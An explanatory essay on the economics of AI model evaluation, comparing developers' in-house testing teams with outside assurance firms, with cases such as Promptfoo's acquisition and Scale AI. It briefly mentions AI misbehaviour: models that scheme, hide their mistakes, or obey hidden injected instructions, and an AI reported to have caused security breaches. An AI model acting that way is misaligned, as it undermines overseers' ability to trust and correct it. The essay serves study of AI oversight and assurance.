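# Will AI developers' in-house evaluation teams make outside AI assurance firms redundant, and what market would result?

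## What do in-house teams and outside evaluators each do?

Companies that train AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test them before release. These developers' own staff do most of the testing, but the developers also invite nonprofits, hire specialist firms and give government institutes early access. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it. Far more organisations train no models and use someone else's in their products or daily work. These deployers also need to test, because a model with excellent general scores may still write poor discharge letters for a particular hospital.

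A small industry, usually called AI assurance, now does some of this work. Developers' in-house teams see every model first and have access to parts of it that most outsiders never see, so they might make the outside firms redundant. Judging whether they will requires knowing what each side does now and what a few loosely used terms mean.

### Evaluation, assurance, audit

An evaluation is a designed test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. It can be a list of exam questions with a scoring script, or a simulated company network that the model has to break into. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave. They often try to get past the model's refusal to help with something dangerous, and a prompt that does so is called a jailbreak.

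An evaluation produces a finding, which may never be shared outside the organization. Assurance means gathering and reporting evidence so that someone else can rely on a claim about an AI system. An audit is assurance in which an independent body checks a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard for audits of frontier models, which it defines as the most capable general-purpose models of their time, including those up to a year behind the best. Such an audit covers the developer as a whole, including its security, its governance and the models it uses only internally, and requires deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, auditing of this kind did not yet exist as of December 2025, though it accepts one review of an Anthropic risk report as an early example at the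 lowest of its four levels of assurance.

The reviewer in that case was METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Most of what METR and others do is evaluation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR reported on the model's ability to do AI research, and added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. (A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a model.)

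Definitions of audit and assurance vary. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow theirs from business accounting. They describe an audit as looking at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and as having punitive connotations. They say assurance also looks at how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They treat the audit as one part of assurance.

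Developers carry out first-party checks on their own models, customers carry out second-party checks when they try a model on their own work before buying, and independent bodies that are neither developer nor customer carry out third-party checks. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on a loose reading could include another department of the same company. The ordinary meaning, someone outside the company altogether, is the one that matters for whether outside firms have a future.

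### One model, from training to use

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted users and blocks less of that work.

Some testing starts while a model is still in training, when Anthropic takes snapshots of it. The company also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model could do for a criminal who got past the refusals. It uses workers from data-work platforms to compare answers, check them for safety and try to provoke bad ones.

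Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations. One of them, CoBench, gives the model a snapshot of Anthropic's infrastructure from a past date, including the code, logs and internal messages, and asks it to find the cause of a fault that the company's engineers later solved. In another, an automated attacker can call the model 400 times, see which calls the safeguards blocked, and go back to try a different approach. Staff also used the model in their daily work, and Anthropic gave its researchers' experience the most weight when judging whether the model could automate AI research.

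The outside evaluators had less information. METR could query the model for 10 business days and see its written reasoning. It also had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member (METR, 2026). It based its assessment primarily on this information and its knowledge of earlier models, supplemented by a small number of its own tests. An evaluation labelled "independent" can therefore rest largely on evidence from the developer.

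Anthropic contracted red-teamers to test the safeguards on Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some by hand. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its automated attacker, Shade, on tasks the company had written. Anthropic's in-house team also uses Shade to test whether an attacker can hijack the model by hiding instructions in material the model reads while coding. Because the in-house team runs this test with a vendor's tool, it is hard to say whether the test is evidence for or against the vendor being redundant.

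Government institutes sometimes take part at this stage. For its Claude Opus 5 model, Anthropic published results from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests alongside its own. Outside evaluators' findings inform the decision to release a model, but the developer makes that decision.

Outside evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one that is released. METR's observations on the next model, Mythos 5.2, date from 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before its release, and concern a snapshot that METR (2026) elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers were using the model in their own work, including on software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

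Selected customers also get early access. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, the head of applied research at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, describes early tests on complex legal tasks. This second-party check is probably useful to law firms, although OpenAI chose whom to quote.

Once the model is on sale, outside evaluators can test it without the developer's invitation. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on the firm's own index. Other evaluators review developers' published documents without setting out to test the model. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a research centre compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and verifiable the reporting was.

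### Four uses of a test

The same test can serve several purposes, and the case for using an outside evaluator depends on the purpose. An outside evaluator is redundant for a given purpose if the people relying on the result would lose nothing by using the in-house team's result instead.

Much testing serves to improve the model. Engineers find a fault, change the training or the safeguards, and run the test again. They don't need to convince anyone outside the company of the result. Developers still bring in outside evaluators for this work when they lack a specialist, in biosecurity for example, or need more staff before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, calls this supplementation. Developers can take this work back most easily, by hiring the specialist or licensing the software.

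A developer also tests a model to decide whether to release it. Whoever reads the results wants to know what the tests missed, and rerunning the same tests won't show this. The Forum gives two examples of outsiders who bring their own methods: METR, which has task suites for autonomous AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, the covert pursuit by a model of aims its overseers would not accept. The value of such a second opinion depends on how much the methods differ. A developer could set up a separate team to provide one, and the Forum accepts that internal assessors can do this kind of work if they are independent enough of the original testers.

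In-house teams have a harder time proving things to people outside the company. In April 2026, during the launch of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. OpenAI may well have been right, and it evidently did not need the institute's test for its own launch decision, but readers with no particular reason to trust OpenAI needed that test to check the company's claim.

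The last use is showing that a system works in one deployer's setting. Kim and colleagues tried out their assurance process on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The process consists of interviews with the people responsible at each stage, a rubric of good practice, and a report with recommendations. No one could tell from a general-purpose model's benchmark scores whether a housing tool suits the agency and its applicants, whoever ran the benchmarks.

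Brundage and colleagues leave deployers out of their auditing scheme partly because developers control a model's basic capabilities and behaviour and deployers mostly do not. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model, and that an audited model still needs checking in the high-risk settings where people use it. If that is right, a bank would still need someone to test its loan assistant even if the developer's in-house team became so good that nobody paid for a second test of the model. The bank might use its own staff for this rather than an outside firm.

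The Forum holds that third-party assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it. On this view, a developer still needs its own testers, but it remains open whether the developer, or anyone else, could do without outside evaluators.

### Who the outsiders are

METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Specialist testing firms such as Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs provide skilled testers to attack AI systems and charge by the engagement. Gray Swan also makes testing software. Strong in-house teams can help a company that sells such tools, because they are its customers.

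Professional-services firms with backgrounds in accounting and consulting, such as Deloitte and PwC, sell AI assurance to companies whose books or processes they may already know. Certification bodies check a product or an organisation against a published standard and issue a certificate. The British Standards Institution tests algorithms, models and datasets, and follows an international technical standard when testing for bias. Certification bodies can themselves be accredited by a higher body, which confirms that they are competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already exist, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found none from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

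Government institutes don't sell anything. The two most active with frontier developers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK institute has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty and larger simulations, including a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Two newer arrangements span all these categories: evaluators who work inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee, and verification bodies licensed by a public authority.

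### How big the market is

The UK has published unusually detailed figures for its AI assurance market. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. It estimated that these firms employed 12,572 people and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus their spending on bought-in goods and services). The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis.

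Of those 524 firms, only 84 are specialised AI assurance companies. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, 225 are AI developers, and 33 are in-house adopters. Almost half of the firms therefore build AI or adopt it themselves, so the headline figure doesn't measure how much work goes to outsiders. It also excludes universities, research organisations and nonprofits such as METR, because they do not provide commercial services. DSIT found that the products on sale fall into two main groups, technical tools for assessing AI systems and a broad group of consulting, training and procedural services, so not all of them are tests.

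The specialised firms made up 16 per cent of the firms and contributed £0.36 billion, a bit over a third of the total. Most of them are small or very small. An earlier government study had found just 17 such companies, so their number was rising fast. In September 2025 the UK government still described third-party assurance firms as a "relatively small portion" of the market. It put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, presumably a narrower count than the 524.

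DSIT's 2024 report projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. A year later, the government projected over £18.8 billion in gross value added by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Reaching that figure from £1.01 billion in 2024 would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. Both projections come from a government that wants the industry to grow, and both cover the whole mixed market, including developers.

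## Why would a developer test its own models instead of buying the service?

A developer that needs a model tested can employ testers or hire an outside firm, just as a company that needs legal advice can employ lawyers or hire a law firm. Economists call this choice "make or buy". The theory starts with *The Nature of the Firm*, in which the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why, if markets direct resources so well, anyone keeps staff instead of buying each piece of work from whoever offers it most cheaply. In the Lancashire cotton industry of the time, a weaver could work without an employer by renting power and floor space and getting looms and yarn on credit.

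Coase argued that firms do work in-house because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price, negotiate a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. An employer does most of this once, when hiring, and can then tell employees what to do. A firm should therefore bring work in-house until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), which summed up his career's work on the subject, explains that buying gets expensive when one side has to invest in something worth little outside the relationship, such as a machine that makes parts for a single customer. Each side can then press the other for better terms, because neither can easily leave. No contract covers every eventuality, so they can't rule this out in advance, and the more uncertain the work, the more often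 they have to renegotiate. If they deal with each other often, the bargaining costs can add up to the point where it is worth setting up a department instead. Williamson recognized that departments have costs too, because they bring bureaucracy and their staff have less to fear than a supplier who can lose the account.

### Why model tests are awkward to buy

Testing a frontier model fits Williamson's description of an expensive purchase fairly well. Anthropic's CoBench test is an extreme case of a specialised investment, since a vendor could not build it without a copy of the company's internal records and could not sell it to anyone else afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum explains that even to repeat an ordinary test properly, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. Some of the techniques are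 trade secrets, and developers cannot safely share some of the infrastructure outside the company.

Developers also test constantly, starting on the next model soon after each release. Only about ten weeks separated the releases of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 would take up a fifth of that time, not counting the time needed to agree terms and set up access. An in-house team has standing access and can start testing a new snapshot the day it exists.

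The hardest thing to put in a contract is what the testers should do when a model surprises them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that drawing out a model's full abilities can take repeated attempts tailored to that model, and that it is often hard to separate designing a test from running it and interpreting the result. If a model snapshot turns out to be good at hiding its mistakes, the developer's manager can move employees onto the problem that afternoon. A vendor on a fixed engagement would first have to agree a new scope and price, possibly two weeks before launch, when the developer is in no position to negotiate.

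Secrecy is another reason to test in-house. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers are warier of giving access before release than after it, because they want to keep their intellectual property from competitors. A tester who works for several developers learns roughly what each is about to launch and where it is weak. Confidentiality agreements help, but a developer can't easily tell whether a vendor has leaked something.

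Computing power is another reason to test in-house. Some tests can be expensive because they let a model work on a problem for a long time or try it many times. A developer already has the machines and can run a test when they are idle, whereas an outsider has to pay for usage or ask for an allowance.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of in-house testing is what happens to the results. Engineers who can read every transcript of a failed test can use the failures to change the training. A vendor who wants to reuse a test has a reason to keep its contents private, since a model trained on the questions will do well on them whether or not it has improved. The developer then gets a score and a summary, which are much less useful to its engineers. (For the same reason, a developer that trains on its own test needs a fresh one to find out whether the training worked.)

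The shortage of skilled people is a less clear-cut reason to test in-house. According to the Forum, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, so a developer may find nobody suitable to hire. But if experts in, say, engineered viruses are scarce, it is also wasteful for every developer to employ its own. Thurnherr and colleagues rate evaluation development by AI companies as expert and cost-effective, and their main objection is the developer's conflict of interest. That objection matters little for work whose only purpose is to improve the model, and the argument for an in-house team is then mostly about cost.

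### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an in-house testing team costs $20 million a year in salaries and equipment, however many tests it runs. Each test costs a further $0.2 million, mostly for computing. Buying a test costs $1.2 million, which covers the vendor's price and what the developer spends on giving the vendor access, including lawyers, security checks, and engineers to answer questions. These figures are illustrative, and real ones would vary by type of test.

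Each test the team runs saves $1 million compared with buying it, so the team pays for itself once it runs more than 20 tests a year. Ten tests would cost $22 million in-house and $12 million outside, while 40 would cost $28 million in-house and $48 million outside. A frontier developer that tests every snapshot for general abilities and common jailbreaks will pass 20 quickly, so it has little apparent reason to buy this routine work.

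Suppose three developers in a field each need only ten tests a year. If each builds its own $20 million team, a test costs $2.2 million on average. A single specialist with the same team and the same running costs per test could serve all three, spreading the $20 million over 30 tests and lowering the average to about $0.87 million. Using the specialist is then cheaper as long as its profit and the cost of granting it access total less than about $1.33 million a test.

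The margin shrinks as each developer tests more, because a busy in-house team already spreads its fixed cost widely:

| Tests per developer per year | Own team, average cost per test | Specialist shared by three developers, before access and profit | Most that access and profit can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.20m | $0.87m | $1.33m |
| 30 | $0.87m | $0.42m | $0.44m |
| 100 | $0.40m | $0.27m | $0.13m |

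The table assumes that one team can handle all the work and that the three developers don't all want that team in the same week. The first assumption gets less plausible further down the table. Developers also often launch close together, so in practice a specialist would need spare staff and would charge for them.

Testing in specialist fields such as biology and cybersecurity may stay outside for longer than general testing, because the experts are expensive and a single developer may not have enough work to keep them busy. The Forum says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or the expertise. Secrecy also makes in-house testing harder. Thurnherr and colleagues write that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and, in some areas of national security, impossible for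 the most sensitive material. They also warn against overestimating this obstacle, since much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance. For instance, a test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a laboratory method need not contain any secrets.

Whether developers can share a specialist also depends on whether its tests transfer from one model to another. Thurnherr and colleagues call some evaluations "model neutral", meaning that they can be designed without access to the particular model they will test. For example, the same simulated networks can be used to test how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's models hack. Coaxing a model past its safeguards transfers less well, because some of the work must be redone for each model. The specialist's advantage is therefore largest in fields where the main expense is knowledge of biology or hacking rather than knowledge of the model.

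A vendor can avoid much of the burden of arranging access to unreleased models by selling software. When Anthropic's staff run Gray Swan's automated attacker themselves, Gray Swan does not need to see the unreleased model, and it still spreads its development costs over all its customers. Selling software may survive the growth of in-house teams better than selling testers' time.

### When AI does the testing

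Much of this work no longer needs a person at every step. An AI model can write attack prompts, try them, grade the answers and choose what to try next. Both Anthropic's staff and its contractors already use automated attackers. Automation cuts costs for in-house teams and vendors alike, so one might expect it not to affect a developer's choice between them.

The illustrative figures suggest that automation would strengthen the case for in-house testing. If it halves the fixed cost of a team to $10 million and nothing else changes, an in-house team saves money above ten tests a year instead of 20. For a developer that needs only ten tests, the average cost per test falls from $2.2 million to $1.2 million in-house and from $0.87 million to $0.53 million at the shared specialist. The specialist is still cheaper, but the difference, which has to cover access and profit, has halved to $0.67 million.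 Automation also reduces the cost of testing more than the cost of contracts, security checks and negotiations over who may see what. Those costs therefore make up more of the price of an outside test, and the developer avoids them by using its own staff.

A developer's staff can also use a new model as a tester before anyone else can buy it. Anthropic's engineers used Mythos 5.2 before its release, though for work other than testing. A vendor usually has to use models already on sale.

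Automation helps less with tests that can't be run entirely on a computer. A study of whether a model helps volunteers in a laboratory still needs benches, supervision and weeks of time. Automation may also encourage developers to test far more often, which would again favour in-house teams, since they need enough tests to justify their cost. On balance, automation probably moves routine testing in-house and leaves vendors with the work that needs rare knowledge or physical facilities.

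### Testing tools inside the platform

Deployers can also get their tests from a developer. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a startup whose software automatically attacks AI applications to find weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build this testing into Frontier, its platform for companies to build and run AI agents. The tests check whether agents leak data, misuse their tools or obey instructions hidden in what they read.

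OpenAI, Promptfoo's founders and Bloomberg all describe an agreed purchase. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, announced it in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. OpenAI said the deal still had closing conditions to meet.

Promptfoo, founded in 2024, was already widely used. Its founders say that more than 350,000 developers have used it and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, rely on it. A company that builds agents on Frontier will be able to run such tests without finding a vendor, putting it through a security review or signing another contract. These are the costs that Coase had in mind, and a small toolmaker will struggle to compete with a product that spares its customers all of them. OpenAI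 also plans built-in reports that help customers document their testing for governance and compliance, so the bundle would also cover some of the paperwork involved in assurance.

Bundling tests with models has limits, though. A bank that uses models from three developers may not want three sets of test results that it can't compare, and it may hesitate to rely on a test from the company that sold it the model. Promptfoo's founders say that the software will remain open source and that they will continue to serve existing users, which would let a deployer run it without Frontier. It is less clear whether OpenAI will keep improving it for customers who use rival models. Toolmakers that offer the same generic attacks seem the most likely to lose customers. A firm that knows how a hospital or a housing agency works is at less risk, because a bundled tool doesn't come with that knowledge.

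### Buying the tester

A developer can also bring specialist skills in-house by buying the company that has them. The largest known attempt was by OpenAI, which considered buying Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models to find out why they behave as they do (interpretability). According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had a stake in Goodfire.

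The Information's report supports only the claim that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire. A second article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes the talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports second-hand that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. Goodfire did agree in November to work inside OpenAI as an outside assessor.

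The refusal, if the account of it is right, is consistent with the shared specialist's costs. If the specialist in the example loses one of its three customers, it spreads its costs over 20 tests, at an average of $1.2 million each. If only its new owner remains, the average rises to $2.2 million, the same as for an ordinary in-house team. The buyer may still think the price is worth paying to get a skilled group quickly or to stop a rival from having it. In May 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to buy Stainless, which makes developer tools and supplies OpenAI, for at least $300 million. Stainless doesn't test models, but the case shows that a developer may try to buy its rival's supplier.

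### What happened to Scale AI

Scale AI is a test case for whether a developer's rivals leave a supplier when the developer buys a stake in it. The company supplies developers with data that people have written or labelled for training models, and it also evaluates models. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in it for about $14 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang.

Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to cut ties within days, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' sources said Microsoft and xAI were backing away too. The developers worried that Meta would learn their plans, because customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototypes. An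 outside firm that tests unreleased models would see material at least as sensitive.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. A spokesperson told Bloomberg's Rachel Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI had begun winding down its work with Scale before Scale's deal with Meta, because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer had talked of continuing the work, saying that the company didn't want to "ice the ecosystem because acquisitions are going to happen".

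Scale AI (2026) reported its highest revenue ever for 2025 and said that its data business had done best in the second half of the year, after its deal with Meta. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts the total at just under $1 billion. These figures don't show whether Meta's rivals stayed, because much of the money may have come from Meta. Meta had agreed to spend at least $450 million a year with Scale for five years, or over half of its annual AI spending if that was lower, according to TheFly, a financial news service relaying an earlier Forbes report.

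Scale's revenue figures put rough bounds on the effect. If Google was the largest customer in 2024, at $150 million, then Meta paid no more than that, and customers other than Meta paid at least $720 million. If Meta paid the full $450 million in 2025, the others paid only about $550 million, which is a clear fall. But the deal came in June, and if Meta paid for only half a year, the others paid about $775 million, which could be a fall or a small rise. We therefore can't tell from the revenue figures whether the rivals stayed, particularly as Scale was also winning other kinds of customer.

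Scale's later history suggests that many of them did pull back. About a month after the deal, it cut roughly 14 per cent of its workforce. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that in December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that refines and evaluates models for the big developers. Several clients, including competitors of Meta, had paused their business after the deal, according to Faisal. But the article still lists OpenAI and Google among the developers this team serves, so the break may not have been complete or permanent. Scale says it is still investing in the work.

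Customers that don't compete with Meta had no such reason to leave. The Pentagon raised a $100 million contract with Scale to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale has focused much of its effort on government and large companies since its deal with Meta. A testing firm bought by a developer might similarly lose other developers as customers but keep deployers. Software like Promptfoo's should lose fewer customers than a service would, because customers can run it on their own machines without showing the new owner an unreleased product.

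The customers who left Scale still needed the work. Handshake, a competitor, told Reuters that demand for its services had tripled overnight, and Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Both had an interest in saying so. The head of Mercor, another competitor, said that many developers now wanted to employ their own labellers to keep their data secure, but Mercor also had an interest, since it sells technology for recruiting them. Developers that lost a shared testing specialist to a rival would likewise have to choose between finding another supplier and hiring their own staff. On the illustrative figures, a developer that needs ten biology tests a year would look for another specialist, and one that needs a hundred would probably hire its own team.

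## What can an outside evaluator supply that an in-house team cannot?

If only the developer reads the results, the choice between an in-house team and a hired specialist is mostly about cost. But customers, regulators and insurers also want to know whether a model is safe, and they have to decide whether to believe the developer. An excellent test does little for them if they can't tell it from a poor one, so credibility is a separate product from testing.

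*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies can't credibly evaluate AI systems they have built, however good their methods, just as they can't audit their own accounts. This conclusion favors the method of independent evaluation that the paper promotes. Economists have studied when buyers can believe sellers for over fifty years, and their answer depends much more on the circumstances.

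### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how a market can fail when only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose, with dollars added to his model, that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to buyers. Every car should then be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth an average of only about $560 to buyers. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers, on average, than the price, so none sell.

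A developer that spends heavily on safeguards is like someone selling a good used car. If customers can't tell the developer from a careless rival, they won't pay it more. Akerlof counted the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

The AI market hasn't collapsed, because customers can judge many things for themselves. A law firm soon finds out whether a model drafts good contracts, but it can't easily find out whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, or how the model behaves when nobody is checking. The lemons problem concerns these hidden qualities. Customers may not want to pay for some of them, since the harm would fall on other people. In those cases, the developer has to convince a government rather than a buyer.

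Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* Participants could delegate decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. When participants knew nothing about the individual systems, they used AI too little if bad systems were rare and too much if they were common. Seeing an accuracy score for each system, but not a second measure of quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but didn't make them delegate more often. Even participants who saw both measures delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. Reliable information seems to help people choose between systems more than it persuades them to use one. The researchers guaranteed the scores, which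 a seller can't do as easily.

### When silence gives a seller away

If sellers can prove what they know, the market may not need a certifier. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If the label gives no number, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

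*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes a process economists call unravelling. The best firm discloses its quality to stand out, then the second best does the same, until only the worst has anything to gain from silence. If AI worked like this, readers would assume that a model had done as badly as possible on any biology test left out of its system card, so developers would publish the results without any outsider's involvement.

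Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result, on the demanding condition that the buyer can verify both what the seller reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card can't do that. If a developer leaves out a biology test, they can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test, so a developer can hide a bad result by omitting it.

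Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only part of the data, and found that the seller then reports the most favourable part. Suppose a developer runs 40 safety tests, knows readers will look at only ten, and publishes its ten best results. Every figure is true. A careful reader would assume the other 30 results were no better than the worst of the ten, but wouldn't know how much worse they were. Dranove and Jin add that unravelling can also fail because disclosure costs money or because customers don't notice missing information.

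An outside evaluator with enough access can confirm that the developer has left out nothing important. It can also judge evidence that the developer has good reason not to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. But outsiders can't yet fully meet Milgrom's condition either. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest of the Brundage paper's four levels of assurance, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

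### What a certifier has reason to reveal

An outside evaluator also has to disclose what it learns. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, give a simple version of the argument. Each seller privately knows how likely its product is to be good. The certifier sells a certificate that involves no test, and every seller except the worst buys it, because customers would take a missing certificate as a sign of the worst quality. Stahl and Strausz (2017) likewise argue that when sellers pay for certification, its absence is informative. In Celik and Strausz's running example, trade without a certifier produces average gains of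 0.25, in arbitrary units. The certifier takes all of these gains by charging 0.25 for the certificate, while customers learn nothing useful about the sellers that have one.

The certifier can do better by offering the same empty certificate at many prices, so that each seller reveals its confidence through the price it chooses. This raises the gains to 0.33. Revealing every product's true quality would raise them to 0.50, but the certifier's most profitable plan in this example involves no testing, even though tests are free for it to run. Sellers with good products gain most from a real test, so if the certifier offered real tests to weak sellers, strong sellers would pose as weak ones to get a better deal. The certifier would have to give up income to prevent this.

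A badge for safe AI could work the same way. Every developer would have to buy it to avoid looking like the worst, and the public would learn almost nothing from it. But the theory assumes a single profit-maximising certifier, whereas AI has several outside evaluators, and some, such as METR and the government institutes, aren't run for profit. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, although Dranove and Jin warn that it also lets sellers shop around for a lenient one. A model's safety also depends on the developer's effort, and *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that producers have an incentive to make that effort only if the certifier reveals information. Anyone who relies on an outside evaluator should still ask how bad a model would have to be to fail.

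### How much a second test adds

Even an honest outside evaluator may add little if its test misses the same faults as the developer's. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 models are safe and 100 are unsafe, and that every safe model passes every test. The in-house test wrongly passes half of the unsafe models, so 50 of the 950 models that pass it are unsafe, or 5.3 per cent. The outside test wrongly passes only one unsafe model in ten, so 10 of the 910 models that pass it are unsafe, or 1.1 per cent.

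If a model has to pass both tests, the result depends on whether the tests miss the same unsafe models. If their errors are independent, the in-house test catches half of the ten unsafe models that the outsider misses. That leaves five unsafe models among the 905 that pass, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the outsider misses only models that the in-house team also misses, all ten get through and the in-house test adds nothing to the outside one.

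| Tests a model has passed | Unsafe models that get through | Share of passed models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| In-house only | 50 | 5.3% |
| Outside only | 10 | 1.1% |
| Both, independent errors | 5 | 0.6% |
| Both, outsider misses only what the in-house team also misses | 10 | 1.1% |

The outsider does better here only because the example gives it a sharper test. For finding faults, using a different method matters more than who employs the evaluator. If the outsider repeated the in-house test, it would miss the same 50 unsafe models, and the share would stay at 5.3 per cent. A different test that also missed half of the unsafe models, but independently of the first, would leave 25 unsafe models among the 925 that pass, or 2.7 per cent, even if another department of the same developer ran it.

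Who employs the evaluator affects how far readers trust the reported result. Suppose the in-house test is perfect and catches all 100 unsafe models, but readers suspect that the developer would announce a pass anyway for one in five of them. They would expect 20 of the 920 announced passes, or 2.2 per cent, to be unsafe. For these readers, the perfect in-house test is less informative than the outsider's imperfect one, provided that the outsider reports honestly (which is harder if the developer pays it). Better testing can't reduce the 2.2 per cent, because the doubt is about the reporting. One in five may be much too harsh on real developers. At one in ten, the two tests would be equally informative, and below that readers would learn more from the in-house test.

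Separate ownership doesn't guarantee a different method. Outsiders who trained at the same few companies, use the same public benchmarks or rely on the developer's scores will probably share some of its blind spots. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that independent researchers, as opposed to contractors, add more people and a wider range of expertise, and can respond quickly to new problems. There is some evidence that outsiders look at different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gave developers' own reports scores near zero on environmental effects, privacy and labour, and found that outside evaluations fill some of the gaps. But outside evaluations are limited when the developer doesn't disclose the underlying information.

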